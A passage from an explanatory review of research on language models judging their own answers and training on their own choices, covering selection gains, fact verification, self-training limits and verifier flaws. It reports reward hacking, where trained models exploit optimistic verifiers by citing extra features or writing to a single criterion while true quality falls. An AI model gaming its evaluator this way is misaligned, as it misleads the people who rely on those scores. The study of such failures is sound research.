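| Model size (parameters) | Single-sample accuracy | Gain, probability of "Correct" | Gain, reasoned score | Relative gain, reasoned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2% | 3.4 points | 0.6 points | 1.6% |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8% | 5.3 points | 2.8 points | 10.0% |
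| 7 billion | 76.4% | 4.7 points | 2.0 points | 13.7% |
| 72 billion | 81.7% | 2.4 points | 2.1 points | 14.3% |

The gain in points doesn't keep rising with model size, partly because stronger models have less left to gain. The relative gain does generally rise, and Song and colleagues conjecture that it grows with the logarithm of the computation used in pretraining. But in the older Qwen-1.5 family, the relative gain from reasoned scores fell from 6.9% to 5.5% between the 4-billion and 7-billion-parameter models. The trend also disappeared in two of the three families of instruction-trained models they tried.

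Song and colleagues say that the smallest models gained nothing under nearly all of their judging methods. Their figures support this for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model, which lost accuracy in six of eight variants. But the smallest Qwen-2 model gained in seven of the eight, by up to 4.6 points. Both models gained less than 1 point when they had to reason before judging.

The prompt mattered for larger models too. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model lost 5.6 points when it kept the answers with the highest probability of "Correct", but gained 1.7 points when it used reasoned scores instead.

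### Sudoku and trivia

A model should be better at judging Sudoku solutions than at writing them. Song and colleagues used 4-by-4 puzzles, in which each row, column and 2-by-2 box must contain the numbers 1 to 4. A judge has to check twelve groups of four numbers and confirm that the original clues are unchanged. Solving Sudoku is NP-hard when the grid can be any size, but there are only 288 ways to fill a 4-by-4 grid, so a computer could try them all.

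| Model | Single-sample accuracy | Selection gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 0.7% | −0.1 points |
| Qwen-2 7B | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
| Qwen-2 72B | 8.8% | 17.0 points |
| Qwen-2 72B Instruct | 8.2% | 23.0 points |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1.7% | 5.5 points |
| Llama-3 70B | 1.6% | −0.8 points |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.9% | −0.9 points |

On Sudoku, Qwen-2 72B nearly tripled its accuracy, to 25.8%, by judging its own answers, a far larger improvement than any model made that way on GSM8K. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on GSM8K but not on Sudoku. Large size did not ensure a gain, since Llama-3 70B lost half its accuracy and Llama-2 70B rejected practically all of its correct grids. Song and colleagues suggest that most models had seen plenty of checked mathematics in training but little checked Sudoku. They acknowledge that they arrived at this explanation after seeing the results.

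On trivia, by contrast, the models gained little or nothing from judging their own answers. Qwen-2 72B answered 41.5% of 3,610 factual questions from Natural Questions correctly, and judging its answers added at most 0.3 points. No model gained as much as 1 point, and one Llama-2 model lost 2.3. Song and colleagues argue that judging a factual answer takes the same knowledge as producing it, so judging adds little. However, they report results only for prompts based on the probability of "Correct", which were the less reliable kind in mathematics, so the trivia result is weaker evidence than the mathematics results.

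### One model checking another

A model's gain from judging itself depends on how well it judges and how hard its mistakes are to spot. To separate the two, Song and colleagues had each Qwen-2 model judge the other models' answers, again on GSM8K with reasoned scores. The gains are in percentage points, and only the diagonal shows self-evaluation, where a model judges its own answers.

| Author | 0.5B judge | 1.5B judge | 7B judge | 72B judge |
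|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.6 | 2.4 | 5.1 | 21.6 |
| 1.5B | 0.1 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 15.1 |
| 7B | −1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5.3 |
| 72B | −3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

Bigger judges helped every author more, and almost every judge helped less as the author improved. As a judge, the largest model raised the smallest model's accuracy by 21.6 points but its own by only 2.3. Part of this difference arises because the smallest model had more errors to correct, with 74% of its answers wrong compared with 18% of the largest model's. But even as a share of the author's error rate, the gain was about 29% for the smallest model and 12% for the largest. The largest model's remaining mistakes were probably harder to detect, even for itself.

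### What changed with reasoning models

Lu and colleagues found very small gains when the reasoning models Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 judged their own answers. This seems to contradict Song and colleagues' finding that the relative gain rises with pretraining compute, but Lu and colleagues point out that Song and colleagues tested older model families. The older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models also gained more in Lu and colleagues' data. Post-training made Qwen3 models much better at solving problems but also more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

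The differences between tasks remained in part. Judging helped more on GSM8K, AIME, Sudoku and 3SAT (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions) than on questions about science, common sense or general knowledge. This was true whether models judged their own answers, those of other models in their family or those of models from other families. But the gains from self-evaluation were small on all nine tasks, so the type of task mattered most when a model judged another model's answers.

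Matrix multiplication was among the tasks that gained less. There is a shortcut for checking a matrix product, although Lu and colleagues say there is none. To test whether A × B = C, a computer can multiply both sides by a random vector and compare the results, which takes far less work than multiplying the matrices again. But a language model asked whether a product is correct may well redo the multiplication, in which case the shortcut doesn't help.

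### Learning to recognize a fact before stating it

Davidson and colleagues looked for the source of the difference on factual tasks by controlling what models learned. They invented 150 facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and wrote each in ten different ways. They trained eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on these sentences. After each pass through the data, they asked each model to state the fact ("What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?") and to verify it ("Is Hoibalbali the cure?"). To verify a fact, the model was asked both whether an answer was correct and whether it was incorrect, so a tendency to say yes would not help it.

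In all eight models, verification improved before generation. For a period, each model could verify facts well above chance but state almost none of them. This gap usually closed with more training, though it never fully closed in the smallest Phi-4 model. The training loss, which measures how well the model predicts the sentences, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences drawn from Wikipedia facts. The models' ability to state the invented facts collapsed, but their ability to verify them declined more slowly and then levelled off. It stayed higher in larger models and in those that had trained longer on the original facts.

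They also simulated a changed fact by replacing the old answer with a new one in every training sentence. The models soon gave only the new answer, but when asked to verify, they accepted both. The new sentences didn't include a statement that the old answer was false, and real news often omits this too. Such a model would be little help as a judge between an outdated answer and a current one.

Some of the false statements may have been too easy to reject. In the control questions, for example, the models had to deny that Hoibalbali cures malaria. A model could do that because it knows about malaria, without having learned much about Hoibalbali. Choosing between two invented cures for the same invented disease would be a harder test.

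### GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3

Davidson and colleagues could not control what commercial models had seen, so they chose real facts that the media cover to different degrees: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games, and winning numbers from the Mega Millions lottery, all from 2002 to 2024. They made false statements by changing the index by up to 2%, basketball scores by 1 to 10 points, and two of the five lottery numbers by up to 20.

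Well-covered and recent facts were the easiest to state and verify. The models did poorly on lottery numbers, even for recent draws. Between these extremes, models could verify many facts they couldn't state. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. Suppose two people disagree about a score and one of them is right. If the model's two judgments are independent, it would accept only the right score about 70% of the time and only the wrong one about 2% of the time. In the remaining cases it would accept both or neither.

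These figures overstate the advantage of verification, because a guess is much more likely to be right on a yes-or-no question. Suppose a model knows some of the facts, and for the rest says yes equally often to true and false statements. The share of facts it knows is then the share of true statements it accepts minus the share of false ones it accepts. The last column below applies this calculation to the averages that Davidson and colleagues report across the three datasets, with the models set to low reasoning.

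| Model | States the fact | Accepts true statements | Accepts false statements | Verifies after allowing for guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 36% | 46% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 46% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 17% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 25% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 44% | 34% |

On average, these models could verify about as many facts as they could state. Verification still has an advantage on the 2013 basketball scores, where the same calculation gives 68%, against 50% for generation. The frontier results therefore support an advantage for verification on facts with moderate coverage, but not a general one.

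More reasoning didn't help the models state more facts. With medium instead of low reasoning, GPT 5.4 accepted 90% of true statements but also 39% of false ones. The models never declined to verify a statement, even when they refused to answer the corresponding open question. GPT 5.4 nano, the smallest of its family, often refused to answer the open questions and stated almost no facts correctly.

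The problem with updated facts appeared in a milder form when Davidson and colleagues asked models which song held a given place in the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly American music chart. Models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same place a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. The effect weakened as the weeks got further apart. Old and new answers may coexist in the model, as with the invented facts, or its memory for dates may simply be imprecise.

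### Why the two results on facts differ

Davidson and colleagues propose that Song and colleagues found no gain on trivia because of how often the facts appeared in training. A model can neither state nor verify a fact that appeared too rarely, and it can do both for a fact that appeared often. Judging would help only with facts in between. A benchmark made up mostly of very familiar facts would show no gain, even if the model had learned to verify those facts before it could state them.

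That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen-2 72B got most of the Natural Questions wrong. The remaining questions would have to be mainly about facts it had barely seen. Suppose a model answers a question in the middle range correctly 10% of the time, and accepts 80% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Keeping only the accepted answers would raise its accuracy on that question from 10% to 31%. If 5% of a benchmark's questions were like this, the overall gain would be about 1 point, which is more than Song and colleagues found. So their result requires either very few such questions or a poor judging prompt. Neither group measured how often the answers to Natural Questions appeared in Qwen-2's training data, so the explanation is still a conjecture.

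The two experiments also measured different things. Davidson and colleagues supplied the true answer and asked the model to verify it. Song and colleagues asked the model to judge its own samples, which may not have included a correct answer. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) found that this happens often with obscure facts. The researchers took about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, and sampled 1,000 answers to each from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong.

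Gekhman and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether an answer was correct. On 9% of the questions, it ranked the true answer above every wrong one, even though the model hadn't produced the true answer in 1,000 tries. Choosing the sampled answer that the classifier ranked highest improved accuracy by 12% relative to taking the model's most likely answer. They estimate that accuracy could have improved by a further 40% if the right answers had been among the samples.

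The classifier learned from labelled answers, so this isn't self-evaluation, and it ranked answers better than the model did when asked directly whether they were true. But the result shows that a model can contain enough information to recognize a correct answer it practically never gives. Even a perfect judge choosing among the model's answers wouldn't help on such a question, because the correct one would practically never be among them.

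### When models produce what they cannot judge

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed that language models learn to produce expert-looking work without understanding it as a person would. Their hypothesis predicts that if a person and a model produce equally good work, the person will do clearly better on tests of understanding. A model could therefore fit the hypothesis and still gain from choosing among its own answers, as long as a person who produces equally good answers would judge them better.

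In the first of two tests of understanding, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and human participants chose the right response from a list, on 13 datasets covering dialogue, reading, summarizing and common sense. On 10 of the 13, at least one of the models was better than people at writing responses but worse than people at choosing them. On the summarizing task, GPT-4 chose correctly 100% of the time when the wrong summaries were off-topic but only 19% when they were subtly wrong. People's accuracy stayed high both times.

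In the second test, the models answered questions about text they had written. GPT-4 wrote a story about friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, but when questioned, it said that the story mentioned only one design. People answered these questions more accurately than the models did. West and colleagues assumed, but did not test, that people would do at least as well on their own writing.

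They suggest that training rewards models for reproducing text, and for understanding it only where that helps them reproduce it. The difference may also come partly from the grading. Crowdworkers judged whether written responses were acceptable, while choices were checked against an answer key. In a separate comparison, the crowdworkers often preferred GPT-4's responses to human ones because they were longer and more elegant. If style also influenced their judgments of correctness, the models' writing scores would be too high. Davidson and colleagues think these tasks may involve different mechanisms from factual recall, and they leave open why the difference between producing and judging sometimes reverses.

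A follow-up, *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024), seemed to show the same reversal on factual questions. It had three models answer 905 TriviaQA questions and then judge other models' answers to them. The last column of this table gives the approximate score of a judge that accepts every answer, calculated from how often each of the other models was right.

| Model | Own answers correct | Accuracy judging others | Accepting everything |
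|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 80% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | 62% | 67% |
| PaLM-2 | 66% | 70% | 71% |

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 scored lower as judges than as authors, and PaLM-2, a Google model, scored higher. But the first two columns aren't directly comparable, because a model's accuracy as a judge depends on whose answers it is judging. PaLM-2 did no better than a judge that accepts every answer, so its higher score is little evidence of skill at judging. GPT-4 could clearly tell right answers from wrong ones, despite its lower score. Much of its shortfall came from judging answers by Vicuna-13B, a weak open model, on which it was only 64% accurate.

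Oh and colleagues also had the models judge their own answers. GPT-4 failed to mark about 7.7% of its correct answers as correct, and GPT-3.5 about 18%, often by replying that it didn't know. Such mistakes do little harm when a pool contains many correct answers, since the judge will probably accept some of the others, but they matter much more when it contains only one.

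## Why does the gap limit a model that trains on its own choices?

If a model can pick a better answer than it usually writes, it could train on its picks and learn to write answers like them the first time. It could then repeat this with its new, better answers, perhaps many times, with no outside help. But the model trains only on the answers it picks, so if it passes over the one correct answer in a pool, it never trains on that answer.

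### What one round can teach

A round of self-training usually goes as follows:

1. Sample many answers to each question.
2. Have the model judge them.
3. Keep the answers it rates highly and discard the rest.
4. Train the model to make the kept answers more probable.

Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward, does much the same thing but weights every answer by its score instead of discarding some. In one common form the weight is exp(score/β), and a smaller β gives the scores more influence. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the ratio of the probability of an answer that scores 1 to that of an answer that scores 0 by about 7.4.

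Song and colleagues show how much one round can achieve. The improvement has two parts:

improvement = (accuracy of kept answers − old accuracy) + (new accuracy − accuracy of kept answers)

The first part is the selection gain. The second is the training error, the amount by which the trained model does better or worse than the answers it trained on. If this error is at most ε in either direction, then

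selection gain − ε ≤ improvement ≤ selection gain + ε

Song and colleagues' paper gives the lower limit, and the upper limit follows from the same condition. The error is small when the model imitates the kept answers closely. If the distribution of its new answers differs from that of the kept answers by a total probability of 2%, its accuracy can differ from theirs by at most 2 percentage points.

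In the earlier example, the model has a single-sample accuracy of 40%, a selected accuracy of 50% and an oracle accuracy of 80%. With a training error of 2 points, one round of training brings its single-sample accuracy to between 48% and 52%. The model learns the 10-point selection gain but not the 30-point selection gap between selected and oracle accuracy.

The Codex experiment gives a more realistic case. If Codex-S learned to reproduce perfectly the program it had ranked first out of 100 for each HumanEval problem, it would solve about 44.5% of the problems on its first try, even though it had written a correct program for 77.5% of them. For the 33% that make up the difference, it would have learned to repeat an incorrect program when it had also written a correct one.

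The upper limit assumes that learning does not carry over between problems. A model that practices on easy problems might get better at harder ones that need the same skills, and then do better than the answers it trained on. Song and colleagues consider this possible but did not see it in their experiments. Two of their models beat the limit in the first round, but only because they had learned to put the final answer in the required format. Under more lenient marking, many of their answers would have received credit before training.

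### Repeated rounds

Over several rounds, the model's total improvement is the sum of the selection gains, plus or minus training errors. The total therefore depends on how quickly the gains shrink.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, and a judge accepts 90% of its correct answers and 10% of its wrong ones. Suppose also that the model learns perfectly from the accepted answers and the judge doesn't change. The effect of further training then depends on whether the judge would give the same verdict if it saw the same answer again.

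| Rounds of training | Judge repeats its verdicts | Judge makes fresh errors each time | Judge makes fresh errors and prefers wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| 2 | 90% | 98.8% | 31% |
| 3 | 90% | 99.9% | 23% |

If the judge always gives the same answer the same verdict, then after one round the model writes only answers the judge accepts, and the judge has nothing left to reject. If the judge's errors vary independently from one judgment to the next, further rounds average them out. In the last column, the judge accepts 40% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, so each round makes the model worse.

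Real judges seem closer to the first case. When Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models judge the same answers 64 times each, the larger models nearly always gave the same verdict on most answers. This fits the finding by Buvanesh and colleagues that consistent errors make up most of what remains after many rounds of judging.

Song and colleagues also ran the whole loop on GSM8K with four Qwen-1.5 models. Each model reasoned about an answer, then marked it correct or incorrect. These are its accuracy and its selection gain with this kind of judging, before any training:

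| Model size (parameters) | Single-sample accuracy | Selection gain |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 4.1 points |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.8 points |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 3.1 points |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 3.6 points |

The gain fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all four model sizes. On the harder MATH problems, this took four rounds. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Song and colleagues also tried scoring answers by the probability of the word "Correct". The gain from this method started higher, at about 7 points, but almost vanished after one round. That round pushed accuracy on each question towards 0% or 100%, while judging with reasoning made smaller improvements on most questions.

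Over successive rounds, pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k. Song and colleagues suggest that the model failed to recognize some rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones. This fall can be hard to notice in single-sample accuracy. If training cuts the success rate on a hard question from 5% to 0.1%, single-sample accuracy on it drops by only about 5 points. But the chance of at least one correct answer in 100 samples drops from 99% to 10%, which leaves later rounds with far fewer correct answers to select from.

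To find the cause, the researchers repeated the experiment on the 7-billion-parameter model with two outside judges. When an answer key chose the training answers, pass@k did not fall. When the 72-billion-parameter model chose them, pass@k fell again. Training on selected answers therefore doesn't have to reduce pass@k, and the drop in this experiment came from wrong answers that the judge accepted.

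### Sharpening

A model that trains only on its own output can't gain new information, but it can still improve. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) describes self-training as sharpening, which means moving probability towards the answers that the model itself rates highest. A model may rate an answer highly and still rarely write it, because finding the best answer takes a long search. Training on the result of that search lets the model produce the answer without repeating the search.

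Their theorems use the simplest possible rating, the probability of the whole text. A model can easily compute this for a given text, but finding the most probable text is NP-hard in the worst case. They call a model sharpened if it gives the most probable text a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of questions. In practice, a probability above one half is enough, because each token in the text then also has a probability above one half given the ones before it, so always taking the most likely token produces that text.

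The number of samples needed depends on how often the original model writes its most probable text:

C = average over questions of 1 / P(most probable text)

If that probability is 1% on half the questions and 10% on the other half, C is 55. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples texts and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples roughly proportional to C. They also prove that a simple method comes close to this limit. It draws about C/ε samples per question, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, and trains on the most probable one. With C = 55 and ε = 10%, that is on the order of 550 samples per question.

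This condition is hard to meet for long answers. If each token of the most probable text has a probability of 90%, a text of 100 tokens gives a C of about 38,000, and one of 1,000 tokens gives more than 10⁴⁵. A looser version of the theorem, which also accepts texts nearly as probable as the best one, needs much less.

Reinforcement learning can sometimes avoid the dependence on C. Huang and colleagues prove this for a method that gives a bonus for trying unfamiliar answers. They assume that the most probable text is clearly more probable than any other, and that the family of possible models has a fairly simple structure. In some of their examples, the number of samples this method needs grows polynomially with the size of the problem, while the number needed for training on the best of N samples grows exponentially. Real language models may not have such a structure.

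All these guarantees concern the most probable text, which may be wrong. The model described earlier is right half the time, but its most probable text is wrong, so perfect sharpening would lower its accuracy to zero.

In practice, sharpening often helped. Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question and trained models on the most probable one. The table shows the improvement in accuracy over the original model when the original always picks the most likely token.

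| Model | Questions | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | MATH | 19.2% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | ProntoQA (logical deductions) | 12.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | GSM8K | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B | MATH | 8.9% |

These figures probably overstate the usual improvement, because Huang and colleagues chose combinations of model and task on which picking the most probable answer already worked well, and they report the best point reached during training. Even so, the improvement on GSM8K was small, and an answer's probability was a poor guide to its accuracy there. Before training, nearly every model had produced at least one correct answer in 50 samples for most questions, so there was room for much more improvement than the training achieved.

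### A model of the whole training run

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, try to predict how far repeated self-training will go. They follow two quantities. U_s is the model's average uncertainty about a single answer, measured by its negative log-probability, and U_v is its uncertainty about the answer it selects. They treat lower uncertainty as greater ability. Both quantities fall as long as there is a gap G = U_s − U_v between them:

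dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b) and dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b)

Here t is training time, α and β set how quickly the two quantities fall, and k and b describe how strongly the gap drives the change. If α is larger than β, the gap shrinks exponentially towards b/k, and the uncertainty of a single answer settles at

final U_s = initial U_s − α/(α − β) × (initial G − b/k)

Suppose U_s starts at 1.0, U_v starts at 0.6 and b is 0. If the selected answers don't improve during training (β = 0), single answers end at 0.6, where the selected answers began, which is also the limit for one round. If the selected answers improve half as fast as single ones, both end at 0.2. Self-training can therefore go well beyond the first round's selection gain if the model's picks keep getting better.

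Sun and colleagues fitted these curves to ten passes of training on several small models. For Phi-4-mini, the curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty. This only modestly supports the theory, because many processes that slow down and level off would fit an exponential curve about as well. The equations describe the pattern without explaining what happens inside the model, and Sun and colleagues present them that way.

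A bigger weakness is the use of uncertainty to measure ability, since a model that becomes surer of its wrong answers would also count as improving. Sun and colleagues did measure accuracy separately, though, and it rose considerably:

| Model and questions | Before training | After self-training | After training that included DeepSeek-V3's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, MATH | 30.3% | 45.1% | 46.2% |
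| Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | 73.4% | 88.5% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 36.0% | 49.2% | 52.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 63.1% | 88.7% | 87.9% |

These gains are much larger than the selection gains Song and colleagues measured. One reason may be that Sun and colleagues measured gains on the same questions the models trained on. Some of the gain may also come from learning the answer format, as it did for two of Song and colleagues' models.

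A stronger outside model, DeepSeek-V3, supplied some of the training answers for the last column, so that column doesn't measure self-improvement. DeepSeek-V3 was right on 60.5% of the MATH problems and 91.2% of the GSM8K problems. The models had more to gain from its answers on MATH, where self-training had left them far below its accuracy. The timing of those answers (early, late or evenly throughout training) changed the results by at most 2.2 points.

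Earlier training also affects how much self-training can add. Sun and colleagues compared three versions of a 1-billion-parameter model. The version with the least previous training had the largest initial gap and improved fastest, while the one that had already been through reinforcement learning improved slowest. Lu and colleagues' results for reasoning models are consistent with this.

### Stories that kept improving

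Motwani and colleagues seem to have avoided the early plateau in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B to write better short stories, using a frozen copy of the original model as the judge, and the stories kept improving for more than 1,000 training steps.

At each step, the model writes eight stories from the same prompt. The frozen judge compares every pair on one criterion at a time, such as whether the plot is coherent. A story's score on a criterion is the share of the other seven stories it beats. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps, up to 13. The newest criterion makes up half of the reward, and the earlier ones share the other half equally.

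Suppose there are three criteria, and a story beats six of the other seven stories on the newest criterion, three on one of the earlier criteria, and five on the other. Its reward is ½ × 6/7 + ¼ × 3/7 + ¼ × 5/7, or about 0.71.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, without knowing which model had written which. They preferred the trained model's story 70.5% of the time. Agreement among them was moderate, as is usual for fiction. Outside models also judged the stories, but only to measure the results:

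| Training method | Win rate against the original model, judged by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|
| All criteria from the start, stories scored separately | 57.5% |
| Criteria added one by one, stories scored separately | 55.7% |
| All criteria from the start, stories compared in pairs | 69.6% |
| Criteria added one by one, stories compared in pairs | 73.9% |

Most of the advantage in this test came from comparing pairs. Adding criteria gradually helped less, but it seems to have helped the model keep its variety. The entropy of its output, a measure of how unpredictable its word choices are, ended at 93% of its initial value. With all the criteria from the start and separate scores, entropy ended at 73%, and some of the stories contained strings of meaningless symbols.

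The size of the improvement depends a lot on which model judges it. On a second set of prompts, GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories 69.3% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.5 preferred them 59.2% of the time. When Claude rated each story separately, the trained model's stories scored slightly lower on average than the original model's.

These results don't contradict the limit on a single round. Motwani and colleagues prove that, for a small training step,

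improvement ≈ ½ × step size × selection gain from choosing between two stories

They also express this selection gain as the average difference in quality between two stories, multiplied by how far above chance the judge is at picking the better one, with larger differences counting more. Suppose half of a model's stories have a quality of 0.5 and half have 0.7. Two random stories then differ by 0.1 on average. A judge that picks the better one 70% of the time is 0.2 above chance, so the selection gain is 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02. A perfect judge would be 0.5 above chance, for a gain of 0.05.

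The gain disappears if all the stories become equally good, or if the judge can no longer tell which is better. It turns negative if the model learns to write stories that exploit the judge's mistakes. Otherwise, a thousand small gains can add up to a large one. Stories also have no fixed oracle accuracy, because once the average story improves, the best of eight new stories may be better than anything in the first batch. A mathematics answer can't improve once it is correct.

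When Motwani and colleagues trained on a single criterion, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. This is overoptimisation during training, usually called reward hacking. Adding a new criterion at that point gave the judge something else to reward.

The criteria also bring in outside information. Motwani and colleagues describe the rubric as hand-specified. It instructs the judge to look for believable motives, natural dialogue and themes that the story doesn't spell out, so the model did not have to work out for itself what makes fiction good. To create the training prompts, the original model took existing short stories and wrote prompts that might produce them. The 100-step schedule also drew on measurements of story quality in separate runs. The method therefore didn't rely on the model's judgment alone,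 though it needed no human ratings or stronger teacher during training.

The outside contribution is clearer in the second test, on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, each with a grading rubric. The model improved by 14.6% on the full set, but the 13 training criteria drew partly on those rubrics, so the judge was already using some of what the test rewards. None of the reported experiments removes the criteria, so it's unclear how much the model would have improved with only an instruction to pick the better story.

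### Which judging errors do the most damage

To measure reward hacking directly, researchers need to know the true quality of every answer during training. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task where a program can compute that quality. In the task, a policy allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested, and the model has to explain the decision by citing the features that caused it. The features can combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a program to find every minimal set of features that guarantees a given decision.

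The true score combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) with recall (the share of a minimal set that the model cites). If three features decide the case and the model cites exactly those, it scores 1. If it cites eight features including those three, its recall is still 1, but its precision falls to 3/8 and its score to 0.55.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for 150 steps, using either the exact score or one of several flawed verifiers. None of these runs tests self-evaluation, because the verifiers were all programs except one, which used Claude Haiku. The table shows the true score on new policies after training. The score before training was 0.731. Two of the figures come from separate runs.

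| Verifier used in training | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Uses an outdated policy with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Claude Haiku identifies the cited features | 0.865 |
| Can't tell some similar features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.821 |
| Checks only the decision and ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Checks recall but not precision | 0.692 |
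| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only whether the cited features guarantee the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Misreads 30% of features at random | 0.641 |

One verifier checks only whether the cited features guarantee the decision. It is optimistic, meaning it scores explanations above their true quality on average. Adding features to a set that guarantees the decision can't break the guarantee, so the model learned to cite more of them. In one run, this verifier's score on new policies reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The model also learned to cite extra features when trained with the verifier that ignored precision.

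The verifier that checked only the decision failed for a different reason. The model soon got nearly every decision right, so its explanations earned the same reward. This form of reinforcement learning compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, so the model learns nothing when the rewards are equal, as they were in 137 of the 150 steps.

Verifiers that gave the wrong scores but mostly the right order did little harm. One run with an outdated policy ended at 0.875, although the verifier's own score was only 0.619. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each verifier's selection error, the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations. This is much like the ranking error that Buvanesh and colleagues used, except that a tie counts as half an error. They found that the damage roughly followed

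damage ≈ c × selection error × share of steps with something to learn

Damage is the true score lost compared with exact training. The constant c was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, which score explanations too low. If the selection error were 0.2 and 60% of steps had something to learn, the loss would be about 0.22 with an optimistic verifier and 0.09 with a pessimistic one.

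The difference appears only after this adjustment for wasted steps. In the raw results, the noisy verifier that misread 15% of features did about as much damage as the worst optimistic verifier. But the noisy verifier's score was below the true one, so anyone watching it would have suspected a problem. The optimistic verifiers gave near-perfect scores while the explanations got worse.

The size of the loss also depends on the set-up. In ten repeat runs with different software, models and settings, the verifier that checked only for sufficiency always caused a loss, but it ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations for the difference, and none accounted for it.

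Other evidence on random errors is mixed. Arunkumar and colleagues cite 2026 work by Plesner and colleagues, who report that training on final answers tolerates error rates of up to 15%, and by Mitsuhashi and colleagues, who found that randomly rejecting correct answers did more harm than randomly accepting wrong ones. The model can learn a flaw that an optimistic verifier always rewards, but random errors give it no particular habit to learn.

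A model is likely to overrate its own answers. When Song and colleagues had models score their own answers from 1 to 10, the most common score was 10 for every model. Giving every answer a 10 would only waste training steps. Overrating one particular kind of wrong answer is worse, because training then makes that kind more common.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Even a perfect judge can only choose from what the model writes. In 2025, Yue and colleagues started a dispute about whether this also limits reinforcement learning with an answer key. They found that trained models did better than the original ones with a few samples per question, but that the original models overtook them with many. They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly raises the probability of answers the model could already produce.

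The way these methods work gives some support to that view. If all the answers in a group are wrong, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. The same thing happened in Arunkumar and colleagues' runs where every decision was right. With a success rate of 0.1% and eight answers per group, more than 99% of groups contain only wrong answers. Training can also make a model's output less varied, as it did for Motwani and colleagues when they used all the criteria from the start and scored stories separately.

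However, pass@k does not always fall. Song and colleagues found no drop when they used an answer key to choose the training answers, but they tested only one 7-billion-parameter model on easy mathematics, and they trained it on correct answers rather than by reinforcement learning. Dragoi and colleagues showed that blind guessing also inflates pass@k when k is very large, so an original model could overtake a trained one partly because it guesses more widely.

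Two results from 2026 suggest that training can do more than repeat old answers, but neither is conclusive. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, training with the exact score raised the true score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 on policies that the model had never trained on, so what it learned carried over to new policies. But it may have learned mainly to cite fewer features, which it could already do some of the time.

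Motwani and colleagues compared their trained 4-billion-parameter model with larger, untrained models from the same family. Training raised its win rate from 12.1% to 40.0% against the 8-billion-parameter model and from 1.8% to 27.9% against the 14-billion-parameter one. The original small model might still have written a few equally good stories in thousands of attempts. Ruling that out would require comparing the trained model's ordinary stories with the best of a very large pool from the original.

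Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a million tries, and after training it solves it half the time. The correct answer was always possible, so in one sense training only made it more likely. But before training, drawing 1,000 samples would have had only a 0.1% chance of finding it. The model could hardly have learned to solve the problem by training on that problem alone, because it would almost never have earned a reward. It would have had to learn the necessary skills on easier problems and carry them over, which the limit on self-training assumes doesn't happen.

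## Do written critiques make a model a better judge?

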